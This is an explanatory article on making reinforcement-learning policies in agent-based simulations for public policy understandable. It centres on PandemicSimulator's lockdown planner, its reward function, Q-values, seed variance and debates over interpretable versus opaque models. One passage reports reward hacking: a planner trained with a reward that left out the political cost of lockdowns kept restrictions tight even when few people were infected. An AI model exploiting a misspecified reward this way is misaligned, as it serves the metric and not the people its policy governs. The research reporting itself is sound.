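# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies in agent-based models used for public policy

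## Reinforcement learning inside agent-based models

An agent-based model (ABM) is a computer simulation of many individual people, firms or regions whose actions and interactions produce the overall outcome. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward over time. In recent years, researchers have combined the two to search for government measures such as lockdown levels, tax rates and subsidies. They build a simulated society, have an RL system govern it through the same crisis many times, and keep the strategy that earns the highest reward. The result is usually a neural network that provides a measure for any situation the simulation can produce, but no explanation for it. This is awkward for an official who would have to act on the measure and defend the decision.

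### Agent-based models and hand-written rules

The traditional epidemic model sorts a population into compartments such as susceptible, infected and recovered, treats everyone in a compartment alike, and calculates how many people move from one to the next. An ABM keeps a separate record for each person. In an early example from 1971, Thomas Schelling used coins and graph paper and found that people with only mild preferences about their neighbours could end up in sharply segregated districts, although no rule in the model required segregation.

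This level of detail is useful to governments because many measures apply to particular places or people, such as school closures, limits on the size of gatherings and quarantine for the contacts of a confirmed case. A basic compartment model does not represent schools or gatherings. Governments also cannot test a lockdown on their population before ordering one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CovidSim, an ABM by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, informed decisions about restrictions. Critics of epidemic ABMs object to their simplified assumptions, and a projection is of little use unless the modellers have fitted the model to the place in question.

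PandemicSimulator, an open-source ABM built by AI researchers and epidemiologists in 2020, has become a common way to test RL in this area. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated town of 1,000 people with 300 homes, five offices, one school, a few shops and hair salons, and a hospital that can take ten patients. Each person has an age drawn from US statistics, a household and a fixed routine. Children attend school eight hours a day, five days a week. Adults have an assigned workplace, shop once a week and visit a hair salon once a month. Each hour, a person obeys the current restrictions with probability 0.99.

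The clock runs hour by hour. Each hour the program draws contacts among the people who are in the same place, at a rate that depends on the kind of place, and every contact with an infectious person carries a small chance of infection. If a susceptible person has $n$ infectious contacts in a day, and contact $k$ transmits the virus with probability $a_k$, the chance of catching it that day is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - a_k).$$

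The average $a_k$ in the 2020 version is 0.03, so ten average contacts give $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26 per cent.

Because the modellers wrote all of these routines themselves, they can trace a result back to its causes. For example, banning social gatherings helped the simulated town less than lowering contact rates everywhere. Kompella and colleagues could explain this because contact rates in all the other locations had stayed the same, so a party was just one more place to catch the virus. They also drew the network of who had met whom on each simulated day. The network broke up into many separate clusters under the strictest restrictions, and also at weekends, but on weekdays the looser restrictions made surprisingly little difference. This may be because only the strictest level closes the offices. One run at each level is weak evidence, but anyone who doubts this explanation can change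 the office rule and run the model again.

### The learning loop

Modellers can also write the government's behaviour by hand, as they did before RL. This is hard because today's restrictions change the epidemic the government will face next month, so a good rule has to weigh effects that arrive at different times. RL handles this by repeating a loop.

At the start of each simulated day, the RL system receives an observation, which is the part of the simulation's state that a government could plausibly know. The full state also includes who is really infected. *Interpretable AI for policy-making in pandemics* (Custode and Iacca, 2022), which uses the same simulator, lists twelve numbers in the observation: counts of people infected, recovered, critically ill, dead and never infected, each as a running total and a daily figure, plus the current level of restrictions and a flag for a full hospital.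 The counts come from daily tests of about 2 per cent of people without symptoms, 30 per cent of those with symptoms and everyone in critical condition. The tests are fairly accurate, with 1 per cent false negatives and 0.1 per cent false positives, so most of the missed cases are people who weren't tested. The government therefore undercounts infections and learns of them late.

The neural network then chooses an action. In PandemicSimulator, it can raise restrictions by one stage, lower them by one stage, or leave them unchanged. The simulator runs the simulated population through the day and returns a reward, a single number that rates how the day went. The training algorithm then slightly updates the network so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely in similar circumstances. An episode lasts 120 simulated days, after which the epidemic restarts.

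What training tries to maximise is the expected sum of rewards over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy, which maps observations to actions; $r_t$ is the reward on day $t$; $T$ is the last day; and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages over the chance events that can occur when $\pi$ chooses the actions. Kompella and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. A reward 30 days away then keeps 74 per cent of its weight and one 100 days away keeps about 37 per cent, so the later benefits of a restriction can outweigh its immediate drawbacks.

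A related quantity, the action value or Q-value, is the total reward the government should expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ today and follows $\pi$ from tomorrow on. Many RL methods estimate this number and use it to guide the updates. Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm in PandemicSimulator, trains a critic network to estimate action values alongside an actor network that picks the stage. The critic's estimates guide the actor towards better choices. *Agent-Based Markov Modeling for Improved COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Capobianco, Kompella and colleagues, 2021), the longer journal version of the work, describes what information each network receives. During training, the critic receives the true infection counts, which no government would have, while the actor receives only the test summary and the current stage. After training, the researchers drop the critic and keep the actor.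 The final policy therefore runs on realistic data, although the action values used to train it were estimated with information the actor never receives.

Reinforcement learning involves making mistakes, and *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) calls learning by experiment on real populations infeasible and unethical. The alternatives are historical records and simulators, and most researchers choose a simulator. ABMs need a lot of computation. On a single processor core, one simulated hour of PandemicSimulator takes about 0.025 seconds with 1,000 people and 0.5 seconds with 10,000, a twentyfold rise in time for a tenfold rise in population.

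### Who learns, and two meanings of "policy"

In an ABM, the planner, the simulated people, or both can learn. The planner is the simulated government, whose learned policy sets public measures. In PandemicSimulator, only the planner learns, and the 1,000 townspeople follow hand-written routines. Kompella and colleagues mention another epidemic model, also from 2020, in which individuals learn by RL to avoid infection. Some economic simulations train both at once, so households adapt to the tax schedule while the planner adjusts it in response.

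When only the planner learns, the model has one opaque function but is otherwise readable, and a researcher can still trace what happens after each of the planner's decisions. If the simulated people learn too, their routines are no longer written down as rules, so their behaviour also needs explaining.

The word "policy" can mean a course of action that a government adopts or, in RL, a function from observations to actions. Kompella and colleagues say in a footnote that they use it in both senses. Here, "learned policy" will mean only the function that RL produces, and "public measure" will mean what a government does.

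### The reward in PandemicSimulator

The planner's measures come in five stages, modelled on those that real cities used. The last column of the table shows how much one day at each stage reduces the reward, calculated from the formula below the table.

| Stage | Restrictions | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | Stay home if sick, extra hygiene, gatherings of at most 50 people (25 for those at high risk) | 0.013 |
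| 2 | As stage 1, plus masks, contact rates down 30%, gatherings of at most 25 (10), no school or hair salons | 0.035 |
| 3 | As stage 2, but contact rates down 50% and no gatherings | 0.065 |
| 4 | As stage 3, but contact rates down 70% and no offices or retail stores | 0.100 |

Kompella and colleagues wanted the planner to keep the number of critically ill patients within the hospital's capacity while leaving the economy as open as possible. With their constants filled in, the reward for a day is

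$$r_t = -0.4\,\max\left(\frac{n^c_t - C}{C},\, 0\right) - 0.1\,\frac{\text{stage}_t^{1.5}}{4^{1.5}} - 0.02\,\left|\text{stage}_t - \text{stage}_{t-1}\right|,$$

where $n^c_t$ is the number of people in critical condition and $C$ is the hospital's capacity. The first term penalises patients above capacity, the second penalises the severity of the restrictions, and the small third term discourages frequent changes. Every term is zero or negative, so the best possible score is zero.

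Suppose 14 people are in critical condition, the hospital can take 10, and the planner has just moved from stage 2 to stage 3. The hospital term is $-0.4 \times 4/10 = -0.16$. The restriction term is $-0.1 \times 5.196/8 = -0.065$. The change of stage adds $-0.02$, so the day's reward is about $-0.245$.

Custode and Iacca print the formula with $5^{1.5}$ in place of $4^{1.5}$ and without the third term, which would give about $-0.206$ for the same day. The 5 looks like a count of the stages, whereas the original formula divides by the highest stage number, which is 4. Capobianco and colleagues repeated the 2020 formula unchanged, so that is the version to rely on. This small discrepancy reduces the penalty for a full lockdown by almost 30 per cent, so anyone comparing scores across papers should check which formula produced them.

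The numbers reflect some value judgements that are easy to miss. A day of full lockdown lowers the score by 0.1, the same as having two and a half patients too many in a ten-bed hospital. Having nine or ten critically ill people does not lower it at all. Deaths are not in the formula and affect the score only through their connection with an overcrowded hospital. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the stages arbitrary and say that real policymakers would use the actual economic costs.

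Such choices change what the planner does. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used a version of PandemicSimulator whose training reward covered health and the economy but left out the political damage from harsh lockdowns. The resulting planner kept restrictions tight even when few people were infected. Writing a better reward is difficult. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, gave a language model a very detailed description of the trade-offs they wanted in lockdown rules and asked it to write the reward as code. The code still ranked simulated epidemics poorly for one of the two sets of trade-offs they tested.

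### What the planner achieved

Kompella and colleagues compared their planner with fixed rules. The simplest rule moves from stage 0 to stage 4 once ten people are infected, waits 30 days and then reopens everything. Two variants reopen in steps, spending either five or ten days at each intermediate stage. Two other rules imitate the early responses of Sweden and Italy. Of the first three rules, the one that reopens most slowly limited deaths best, and it became the main baseline.

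After roughly a million training steps, which took about four hours on one processor core, the learned policy beat that rule on every measure in the comparison, including total reward, over 30 simulated epidemics with different random starting conditions. It still performed well when it could act only every third day, and when it was applied to a town of 10,000 people without retraining. Weekly decisions lowered the reward slightly. The paper reports these results only as plots, from which Custode and Iacca estimate that the learned policy's total reward was about $-5$.

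The baselines were fairly weak. Once triggered, each fixed rule follows a timetable regardless of later test results. The experiment is good evidence that a planner which responds to the epidemic does better than one which follows a calendar. It provides little evidence about whether the job needs a neural network, because no hand-written rule in the comparison tightened or loosened restrictions as cases rose and fell.

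No real community has used the policy. Many of the simulator's settings, including how often people meet in shops and offices, are the researchers' best guesses. In 2020 they tuned the average transmission probability until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as in Sweden. For the 2021 article they fitted the model to Swedish hospital admissions instead, which lowered the probability from 0.03 to 0.0206. The planner still outperformed the policies it was compared with, but around day 40 it now switched between stages 2 and 3 rather than between stages 3 and 4. The researchers had also added bars and restaurants, enlarged the networks and doubled the training, so the cause of this change is unclear.

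Kompella and colleagues noticed that the 2020 planner paused at stage 2 before going any lower, which delayed the reopening of schools and kept a second wave small. Moving from stage 2 to stage 1 also ends the mask rule, restores normal contact rates, allows larger gatherings and reopens hair salons on the same day, so the pause alone does not show that the delay in reopening schools made the difference. The researchers left that question open and proposed, as a next step, rewriting learned policies as simpler rules that policymakers could apply.

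A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained black-box policy that a separate method produces after training, and it may not match what the policy does. An interpretable policy is simple enough for a person to read and follow. One example is the small decision tree that Custode and Iacca evolved in the same simulator. In this case people read the policy itself, so there is no separate explanation that could fail to match it.

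## What a learned policy leaves unexplained

Suppose a planner moves a simulated town from stage 1 to stage 3 on day 40. Schools and hair salons close, masks become compulsory, contact rates drop by half and gatherings stop. The planner in PandemicSimulator can move only one stage a day, so imagine one that can jump, with the same observations and the same reward. A health minister who asks why it made this move could want to know any of five things:

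- Which observations led to the move?
- What future did the planner's training associate with it?
- Which trade-off in the reward made that future preferable?
- Which assumption in the simulator made the move pay?
- Would a planner from another training run have done the same?

Saulières (2025) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no standard classification. The survey sorts the work by whether it explains a whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. The minister could ask the five questions about any of these, but a single action is sometimes the wrong choice. The planner that Kompella and colleagues trained switched back and forth around day 40, and an explanation of one day's tightening is of little use if the planner reverses it the next morning.

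### Why one answer does not supply the rest

An analyst might trace the move to the number of critically ill patients and find that, with two fewer, the planner would have stayed at stage 1. The minister would then know what triggered the restrictions, but not what they were for. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) made this criticism of most explanations of RL in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. Researchers had borrowed their techniques from work on classifiers, so the explanations show what in the current situation drives an action but not what the action is meant to achieve. This matters more for a lockdown than for a label on a photograph, because the reward for a lockdown comes over the following weeks.

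*Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of health budgets in Thailand, shows how easily the inputs a policy uses can be confused with its objectives. The researchers measured how much attention their network paid to each kind of input over 20 quarters. In the first four quarters, 67.3 per cent of the attention went to baseline health and demographic risk. In the last eight, 51.2 per cent went to measures of equity, which the researchers took as a sign of long-term objectives. But a high attention weight only means that the network used the equity figures. It doesn't show whether a poor figure raised or lowered anyone's budget, or what the money was supposed to change.

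Even with a forecast, the decision to tighten restrictions depends on the relative weights of restrictions and hospital overcrowding in the reward. In PandemicSimulator, spending ten days at stage 3 instead of stage 1 lowers the reward by about 0.52 for the restrictions and 0.08 for changing stage and changing back. Each patient above hospital capacity lowers it by 0.04 a day. Ignoring discounting, the move is worthwhile only if it prevents a little over 15 patient-days above capacity. If the designers had given overcrowding half the weight, it would have to prevent about 30, so the same forecast could justify the restrictions under one reward but not the other.

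The minister also cannot infer the planner's priorities from the restrictions it chooses. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) describes an ABM of 500 people in which Zhang and colleagues varied what the reward emphasised. The planner chose strict lockdowns until infections had fallen to a safe level both when the reward emphasised health and when it emphasised the economy, so the lockdown alone would not show which of the two it had been trained to prioritise. It was more lenient only when the reward emphasised psychological wellbeing or balanced all the factors.

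The simulator's assumptions are harder to see because they are not among the planner's inputs. The contact rates for shops and offices, for example, stay the same throughout training, so no analysis of those inputs can reveal how much the planner's choices depend on them. An analyst has to change the assumption in the simulator. Running the trained planner in the altered simulator shows whether the move still helps, and retraining shows whether a planner would still choose it.

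When Kompella and colleagues scaled down contact rates everywhere, deaths and critical cases did not fall in proportion. They attributed this to the town's population of only 1,000, in which almost anyone can be a contact of a contact of an infected person unless contact rates fall a long way. Jumping two stages at once might therefore work well partly because the town is so small. The planner's good results in the town of 10,000 are evidence against this, but the researchers did not test the steps separately.

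Finally, all of these answers are about the one network the researchers kept. A different training run might have produced a planner that stayed at stage 1 and scored just as well.

### Delays, hidden infections and memory

*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why RL is harder to explain than classification. Rewards arrive late, it is unclear which earlier actions led to them (the credit assignment problem), and the data points are not independent, because each action affects which situations the system meets next.

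An epidemic has all three problems. Infections show up in test results some days later and in hospital admissions later still, so the figures on day 40 largely reflect contacts that took place under earlier restrictions. If cases then fall on day 55, the move on day 40 is only one possible cause. Bolshov and Chumachenko mention other real-world causes, including new variants and people changing their behaviour voluntarily. The effect of the move is easier to isolate in a simulation, because a researcher can repeat the same epidemic without it, though this works only for causes the modellers included.

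A policy is also harder to explain when the planner observes only part of the simulation. Two simulated towns can report the same test results on day 40 while one has a much larger outbreak among untested people. The planner has to respond to both in the same way, so its response is a compromise between all the hidden situations that produced those results during training. If an analyst looks up the true number of infections and says that the planner acted because the virus was spreading fast, that is a good reason for the restrictions, but it can't be why the planner imposed them, because the planner never received that number.

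Some planners also take in past weeks. Among those that work with ABMs, Zong and Luo's used a seven-day history, Guo and colleagues' used 20 days, and Ohi and colleagues' used 30. According to Bolshov and Chumachenko, Guo and colleagues found that five days provided too little context, while 40 diluted the relevant information. Memory helps with delays, but the same figures can then lead to different restrictions on two different days, depending on what came before. Twelve daily numbers over 20 days also make 240 inputs, so "the number of critically ill patients" no longer fully identifies which observations mattered. Some networks instead compress the past figures into an internal state whose numbers have no labels.

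PandemicSimulator's planner has no such window, although the running totals in its observation give it some information about the past. Planners in economic simulations can also have memory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the AI Economist, a simulation by Zheng and colleagues in which a planner sets tax rates while simulated workers learn how to respond. The planner and the workers both use networks with memory.

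### When the simulated people learn too

In the AI Economist, a tax rate that raised welfare early in training may fail later because high earners have learned to avoid it by shifting income between periods. According to Rawat, Zheng and colleagues kept training stable by having the workers learn under random taxes before bringing in the planner, and by introducing the costs of working gradually.

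If the minister of finance asks what a higher rate was expected to bring, the answer depends on how the workers behaved at that stage of training, and it could be false for a different population of workers. *Artificial Utopia* (2025), a paper on simulating more democratic societies, lists the dynamics of many agents learning at once among the approach's substantial unsolved problems. Such simulations can also settle into several stable outcomes, so the same planner might need a different explanation in each.

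### One training run among many

Chance affects several parts of training, including the network's starting weights, the actions the planner tries and the simulated epidemics it encounters. A computer generates this randomness from a number called a seed, so a new seed gives a new training run. Researchers also use seeds to vary the epidemics in which they test a trained planner. Kompella and colleagues used the 30 seeds in their comparison for testing, so their results show how well trained planners cope with different epidemics, but not whether retraining would produce the same move on day 40.

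In *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control* (2020), Libin and colleagues trained a planner five times for each setting to see how much the results of training varied, and separately ran the learned policy for each district 1,000 times to see how much the epidemics varied. Their model of school closures during influenza outbreaks in Great Britain is compartmental, and simple enough that they could find the best closure schedule by trying them all. The learned policies came close to that schedule in the share of people infected. Even this close match doesn't answer the minister's question, because two schedules can lead to similar numbers of infections while closing schools in different weeks.

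Outside public policy, the effect of the seed can be large. Rawat's survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained five algorithms on simulated robots, changed only the seed, and found differences of up to 2,000 points in the final score. Rawat also cites a recommendation to use at least ten seeds for each configuration.

Explanations can vary between training runs as much as scores do. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies policies that may decline to act, measured how strongly behaviour depended on one factor in three training runs with the same reward. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher who relied on the second run alone would have confidently reported an effect in the opposite direction from the other two. The same problem could also arise in ABMs, although these policies do not come from one.

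Two training runs can produce policies that choose the same actions but depend on their inputs differently. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate the same ideal taxi driver, changing only the random seed. They compared the results with a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events. For a shift of five fares, 82 of the networks behaved identically. The researchers then ranked the inputs of each of these networks by how much a small change affected the output, and the rankings differed. The differences are fairly mild in the rankings that the paper prints. The same five inputs come top each time, but fuel is second for some networks and the taxi's position is for others.

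When the researchers lengthened the shift to seven fares, five networks that had behaved identically began to perform differently. One still finished every time, one finished 94 per cent of the time, one 18 per cent, and two never did. Gross and colleagues conclude that several explanations can be equally valid for the same behaviour, and that it is unclear which to trust. This is a toy problem, and the networks learned by imitation from identical data. RL planners gather their own experience during training, so they have more ways to diverge.

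Similar evidence comes from an epidemic ABM, although it compares algorithms rather than seeds. In *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) trained planners with eight algorithms to schedule lockdowns and vaccinations for 1,000 simulated people. When good masks were plentiful, two algorithms had the same median test reward, 2.81, but one reached what the researchers considered the best outcome in 35 per cent of its test sequences and the other in 79 per cent. Gaur and colleagues obtained these figures with a software library for explainable RL, but they used it to rank the algorithms and did not explain any particular lockdown.

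### Do Q-values explain a decision?

Many RL systems calculate a Q-value for each available action, and these values can look like an explanation. Bolshov and Chumachenko suggest that Q-values make a system more interpretable and help communicate decisions to policymakers. They give this as one possible reason why the deep Q-network, which is built around these values, is so common in epidemic control.

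Suppose the planner's Q-values on day 40 are −3.1 for stage 3 and −3.2 for stage 1. The minister learns that stage 3 was better and that the decision was close, which makes it a natural one to hand to a human. But the Q-values don't show whether the difference of 0.1 comes from two and a half patient-days above hospital capacity, one day of full lockdown avoided later on, or some mixture. As Yau and colleagues put it, a Q-value measures how good an action is without capturing how or why.

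They also proved that the missing information cannot, in general, be recovered from the values afterwards. Their example is a small two-step decision problem. The first choice leads to one of two places, and in each place the better of two actions earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both first choices are therefore worth 2, so someone who knows only that the starting position is worth 2 cannot tell which route the system will take. In a long epidemic, a vast number of different futures could add up to −3.1.

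The proof covers only what an analyst can learn from the values alone. An analyst who also has the planner and the simulator can run the epidemic forward from day 40 and see what happens, but the result may not match what the planner learned. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past hands, and it overestimated the risk of going bust and stopped taking cards too early. Playing the game forward would show the true odds and make the early stop look like a mistake, but it wouldn't explain the stop. To find the cause, the researchers had to record which future states contributed to each value while the player was learning.

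Q-values can also be badly wrong in a planner that behaves well. Rawat gives the example of an owner who keeps or replaces an engine with low or high mileage. The four combinations of mileage and action have true values between 4.1 and 5.3. Rawat left one combination out of the data and set its estimate ten points too high. The other three estimates then satisfied the training equation perfectly but were 7.4 to 9 points too high. The four estimates still ranked the actions correctly, so the owner would make the right choice every time. But they would be poor forecasts, because they were about two and a half to more than three times the true values.

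A further difficulty with PandemicSimulator is that its Q-values come from the critic, so they would reflect true infection counts that the planner did not have on day 40.

### What thirteen epidemic studies offered

The review by Bolshov and Chumachenko is the most direct evidence on how researchers in this field handle interpretability. In December 2025, they searched four databases for English-language studies from 2014 onwards in which deep RL, meaning RL with neural networks, chooses measures such as lockdowns and mask rules. They found 512 records, removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, read the remaining 35 in full and kept ten. They found three more studies in reference lists, for a total of 13.

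Six of the thirteen studies use ABMs, six use compartmental models and one combines the two. The review counts five of the thirteen as using sequence models to take account of the past. Four of those five use networks with memory. The fifth, by Hu and colleagues, uses a reward machine, which divides a long-term goal into stages and bases the reward on the current stage.

The review's few paragraphs on interpretability mention many of the studies more than once. The table counts each study once, under the most specific thing the review credits it with.

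| Contribution to interpretability | Studies | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Readable elements in the design | 3 | 3 compartmental |
| A described pattern in the planner's behaviour | 4 | 3 agent-based, 1 compartmental |
| A realistic simulation only | 5 | 3 agent-based, 1 compartmental, 1 combined |
| None mentioned | 1 | 1 compartmental |

The first row contains the only features that help much with the minister's questions, and no agent-based study appears in it. In one version of Wan and colleagues' planner, restrictions begin at set levels of infection, so anyone can see which observation led to a measure. They also provided ranges for the likely course of the epidemic and curves showing the trade-off between infections and economic cost. In a model of four Chinese cities, a team led by X. Luo let the weights on hospital strain and restricted travel shift over time, so the weights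 on a given day show which concern mattered more. Hu and colleagues' reward machine makes the stages of the goal explicit, which helps somewhat with the trade-off.

The patterns in the second row don't explain why a policy acts as it does. Ohi and colleagues, for example, found that their planner began with a strict lockdown and followed it with short, repeated ones. An official who knows this can anticipate what the planner will do, but can't tell from the pattern whether it results from the reward, the planner's 30-day memory or the way people move around the simulated grid.

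The review treats realistic simulation as a way to increase trust and mentions nine of the studies as examples, five of which offer no other basis for trust. A more realistic simulation does make it more likely that a measure would work outside it. But even in a perfect simulation, the planner could be a network that nobody can read, and the minister would still not know why it chose stage 3.

Bolshov and Chumachenko conclude that interpretability is "not sufficiently addressed across all reviewed studies" and call it a critical gap. The table supports them, but their conclusion rests on a short discussion rather than a systematic comparison. Interpretability was not among the items they set out to extract from each paper, and they did not formally assess the quality of the studies.

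Their selection rules also made readable policies harder to find. The stated rules admit only journal articles, but computer scientists publish much of their work, including work on policies built to be readable, at conferences. The reviewers did not apply this rule strictly, since five of the thirteen papers are from conferences or workshops. The deep-learning requirement probably mattered more. It removed two papers at the last stage and would rule out a plain decision tree. The tree that Custode and Iacca evolved in PandemicSimulator is not among the thirteen. The verdict therefore fairly describes neural-network planners for epidemics, but it leaves out researchers who avoided the problem by not using a neural network.

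### Other recent reviews

No other recent review disputes the verdict, though none tests it directly. Rawat's survey of economics is several hundred pages long and covers taxation, pricing, causal inference and the reliability of training, but has no section on interpretability. It discusses tax planners mainly in terms of the welfare they achieve and how the simulated workers respond. *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology*, a review from 2026, likewise describes researchers judging learned epidemic policies by infections, deaths and cumulative cost. An omission from a broad survey is weak evidence, but this one fits what the thirteen epidemic studies show.

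The 250 papers that Saulières collected suggest that there are plenty of techniques for explaining RL. But many of the survey's examples come from Atari games, a Mario benchmark and a car-racing simulator, where a player can see the whole screen and a bad decision loses the player a life in the game. A minister deciding whether to close schools would probably ask first for a counterfactual explanation, which identifies what would have had to be different for the system to act otherwise. Saulières notes that these explanations are rare in RL.

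## Why explanation is asked for before a policy is used

People may object for different reasons to a minister skipping these questions and adopting whichever measure scored best in simulation. An explanation that resolves one concern may not resolve another.

### Errors that a good score hides

The classic example comes from medicine. In the 1990s, US researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network made the best predictions, but a simpler model had learned from the same data that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. In 2015,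 Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and his colleagues wrote that the team had chosen not to use the network because it might have learned the same rule and nobody could check.

More records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because they contained the same pattern. Tests in a simulator have the same weakness. In PandemicSimulator, for example, people comply with restrictions as fully after three months as on the first day. A planner could therefore learn to rely on lockdowns so long that a real population would stop observing them, and running more simulations would not reveal the problem.

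An official who can read the policy might notice this, but would need to know how people behave in a long lockdown. Doctors recognised that the asthma rule was wrong because of what they already knew about asthma.

### Justifying a measure and contesting it

Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Transparency Imperative* that policymakers are responsible for a measure's outcome, and that citizens can follow the reasoning behind the measure only if someone can trace the recommendation back to the model's specification. If the modellers provide no documentation, they may be the only people able to defend the model's use, and accountability shifts from the officials who made the decision to the scientists who advised them. They point to the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances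 to residents before the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later.

A minister does not always need to know why the planner chose a measure in order to justify it. If ordinary forecasts show that hospitals will run out of beds in two weeks, those forecasts justify restrictions, even if a neural network suggested the restrictions first. But the planner can add most when it recommends something that no other analysis supports, and then the minister has only the planner's score to justify the measure.

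People bound by a measure also need an explanation so that they can contest it. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that an explanation should help someone understand a decision, contest it and see what would have to change for a different result. They had in mind decisions about individuals, such as the refusal of a loan. A shop owner who has to close in a lockdown cannot change the national infection figures, but can dispute the claim that shops spread the virus. In PandemicSimulator, stage 4 closes offices and shops together, so the planner could not close one without the other. To answer the shop owner, the designers would have to defend their list of stages, because no account of the network's reasoning would explain why the two are grouped.

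### Advice that outsiders cannot examine

Scientific advice can also lose credibility if other scientists cannot examine its basis. According to Belfrage and colleagues, when Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published results from CovidSim, critics objected that outsiders could not judge whether it represented the epidemic properly because the group had not disclosed the model's specification. The group released a cleaned-up version of the code in spring 2020, and Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, used it to reproduce the main results.

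People had written the model's rules by hand, so publishing it was enough to let outsiders criticize it. Outsiders can run a published neural network, but they still can't follow how it produces its outputs.

Published accounts of ABMs used in policy projects are often incomplete. Belfrage and colleagues checked 34 publications about ABMs in projects with policymakers for a specification of the model, some validation and a written report to the organisation that would use it. On lenient criteria, 32 publications described validation, but only three had all three elements. They then applied stricter criteria, which required both a standard model description and public code and excluded validation in which experts merely judge whether the results look plausible. None of the 34 met all three criteria, and eight met none. The figures cover only what modellers reported, and the modellers may have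 done more. Even so, they suggest that adding a learned policy would often make a simulation that outsiders already cannot inspect even harder to understand.

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), who trained simulated US states and a simulated federal government to respond to COVID-19, write that learned economic policies should be explainable in order to build trust. They also note that explainability has no agreed definition and that people differ over which explanations they accept. The claim that explainability builds trust is partly a prediction about how people react to explanations, which only experiments can test.

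### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects post-hoc explanation, which any of these arguments might seem to call for in the case of the planner's neural network.

Rudin's main objection is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If it matched that model in every case, it would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. At that rate, over a 120-day epidemic, a minister would receive a false account of the planner's decision on about 12 days.

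Developers usually reply that a readable model would perform worse. Rudin disputes this when the inputs already mean something to people, such as ages and counts. One of the paper's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin also argues more generally that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

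Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. Kompella and colleagues' comparison with calendar-based rules would not meet the milder requirement.

The planner in PandemicSimulator seems a good candidate for a readable replacement because it receives only twelve numbers, each with a plain meaning. However, a planner makes a long sequence of linked choices with no list of correct answers, whereas COMPAS makes one prediction per person, which researchers can later check. Some planners also receive weeks of past figures. Rudin's evidence therefore gives researchers good reason to look for a readable planner, but they may not find one that performs as well.

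### The case for tested but opaque tools

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that evidence that patients improved was enough to justify prescribing aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and the reason it works remains uncertain.

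London considers these cases typical of medicine, where knowledge of causes is often incomplete and sometimes wrong. A demand for explanations can therefore favour tools with a convincing story over tools that work. If the opaque tool is more accurate, rejecting it harms patients. London would instead require developers to specify a tool's task and intended patients, and to show by careful testing that it is reliable for that use.

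A trial from the late 1980s supports London's distrust of convincing stories. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The reasoning was easy to follow, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but the trial found that death rates were higher with two of the drugs than with a placebo. A lockdown rule that any minister can understand could be wrong in the same way. Trott and colleagues favour explainable policies but also warn against reading too much into explanations, because a plausible one may not hold for new data or in a new environment.

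Other philosophers have extended the argument beyond medicine. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in relying on a computer simulation too complex for anyone to follow, provided the process behind it is reliable. They judge reliability by checks on the code and on the simulation's fit to reality, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. John Zerilli and colleagues added in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than they hold people. A minister who gives reasons for a lockdown may also misdescribe what caused the decision.

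### One country, one epidemic

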